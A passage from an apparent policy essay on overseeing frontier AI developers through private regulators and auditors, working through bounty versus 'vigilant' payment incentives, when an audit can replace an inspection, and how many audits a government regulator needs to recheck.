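If the government pays regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, a regulator that invests deters its companies, so it catches nobody and loses 1. It would also catch nobody if it didn't invest, but it would lose nothing. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a regulator that invests never collects it. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe.

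Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator a fixed sum, *g*, but takes it back if the regulator missed an unsafe company that it should have caught. With *g* at 1.2, a regulator that invests keeps the payment and earns 0.2 after costs. One that doesn't invest has unsafe companies, misses them, loses the payment and earns nothing. More generally, investment pays if

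*g* > *d* / (1 − *p*²),

where *d* is the extra cost of good methods and *p* is the detection rate of a regulator that doesn't invest. The rate is squared because in the model such a regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both of two competing companies.

The remedy isn't always stable. If companies become safe whatever their regulator does, a regulator that stops investing keeps the full 1.2, so some regulators grow lax and unsafe companies return. In the simulations, direct government regulation reduced risk more than the market did. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market when the risks are uncertain, because a government regulator with the same detection rate also slowed companies when the benefits of speed outweighed the risk. That conclusion depends heavily on how one weighs speed against a disaster. Like the earlier evolutionary models, this one assumes far more companies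 (50) than frontier AI has.

The calculation above assumes that the government always discovers what the private regulator missed, which may be difficult in practice. Suppose instead that the government discovers a lax regulator's failure with probability *m*. The lax regulator then keeps (1 − *m*)*g* on average, and investing is better only if *mg* is greater than 1. If the government discovers one failure in five, the payment has to be above 5, more than four times as much as before. Bova and colleagues accept that governments must keep their own ability to monitor AI companies.

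Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system has the same effect as a cash bounty if it gives its best ratings to whoever exposes the most unsafe behaviour. An AI evaluator that becomes famous for an alarming discovery may attract more donors than one whose yearly visits helped keep a developer honest. A regulator that licenses auditors should therefore judge them by whether others can reproduce their findings.

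### When an audit can replace an inspection

An audit can replace an inspection only for the claims it covered, and only if a clean result makes a violation unlikely enough. Suppose 10% of claims are false, and an auditor detects half of those, reports them honestly and raises no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance that a claim is false from 10% to 5.3%. If an inspection is worth its cost only when that chance is above 8%, the regulator can skip inspecting the claims that passed the audit.

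If the auditor instead reports only one in eight false claims, roughly the rate for particulates under Gujarat's old system, a clean result still leaves an 8.9% chance that the claim is false, so the regulator should still inspect. For claims whose failure could cause a catastrophe, such as those about the security of model weights, even the 5.3% chance left by the honest auditor is too high. A good audit can shorten the inspection of those claims but shouldn't replace it.

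An audit should trigger an inspection if it finds a serious violation or if the auditor could not get the evidence it needed. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Such a refusal is more useful to a regulator than most tips because it is specific and easy to confirm. A redaction that the auditor publicly disputes is a similar signal, as is a major change to a model after the audit. The regulator needs a legal right to the unredacted report, because otherwise the developer decides which of these signals the regulator receives.

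However good the audits are, some work has to stay with the regulator, because a private auditor working by agreement can't fine a developer, keep a model off the market, protect an employee from dismissal or compel the developer to answer questions.

### How many audits to recheck

The regulator has to repeat enough of the auditors' work to make careless or dishonest reports unprofitable. If an auditor gains *e* from a false report but loses *K* if it is exposed, and a recheck exposes it with probability *q*, the regulator has to recheck a share of audits greater than *e* / (*qK*).

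Suppose an auditor saves $300,000 by skipping work on a $1 million audit, and a recheck would expose this half the time. If exposure would cost the auditor $3 million in lost contracts, the regulator must recheck slightly more than 20% of audits to make skipping the work unprofitable. If the auditor would only have to return its fee, the share rises to slightly more than 60%. If it would lose only $500,000, even rechecking every audit would not be enough. Gujarat's 20% is therefore a reasonable starting point only if auditors have a lot to lose, for example because the regulator can withdraw their licence.

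With ten audits a year and 40 staff-days for each recheck, a little over 20% means three rechecks, or 120 days. The regulator in the earlier examples has 1,000 days, which leaves enough for four inspections of 200 days each. Suppose that audits uncover 30% of violations and that an inspection finds half of what the audit missed. With honest auditors, a violation has a 44% chance of discovery, compared with 25% with five inspections and no audits. If auditors instead conceal seven of every eight violations they find, the chance falls to about 23%, leaving aside anything the rechecks uncover, so the regulator would have done better to ignore the audits and carry out a fifth inspection.

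Rechecking a few claims in every audit may work better than repeating three whole audits. Suppose each of the ten audits covers 60 claims and the regulator rechecks 12 of them, or 20%. If 5% of the claims that auditors approved are false, and rechecking a false claim always reveals the error, the regulator has a 46% chance of finding an error in any one audit and a 99.8% chance of finding at least one across all ten. Every auditor then knows that part of its work will be rechecked, and the regulator learns sooner which auditors it can trust. The regulator should choose the claims at random after the auditor has filed its report, because an auditor that knew the sample in advance could check those 12 claims carefully and neglect the other 48.
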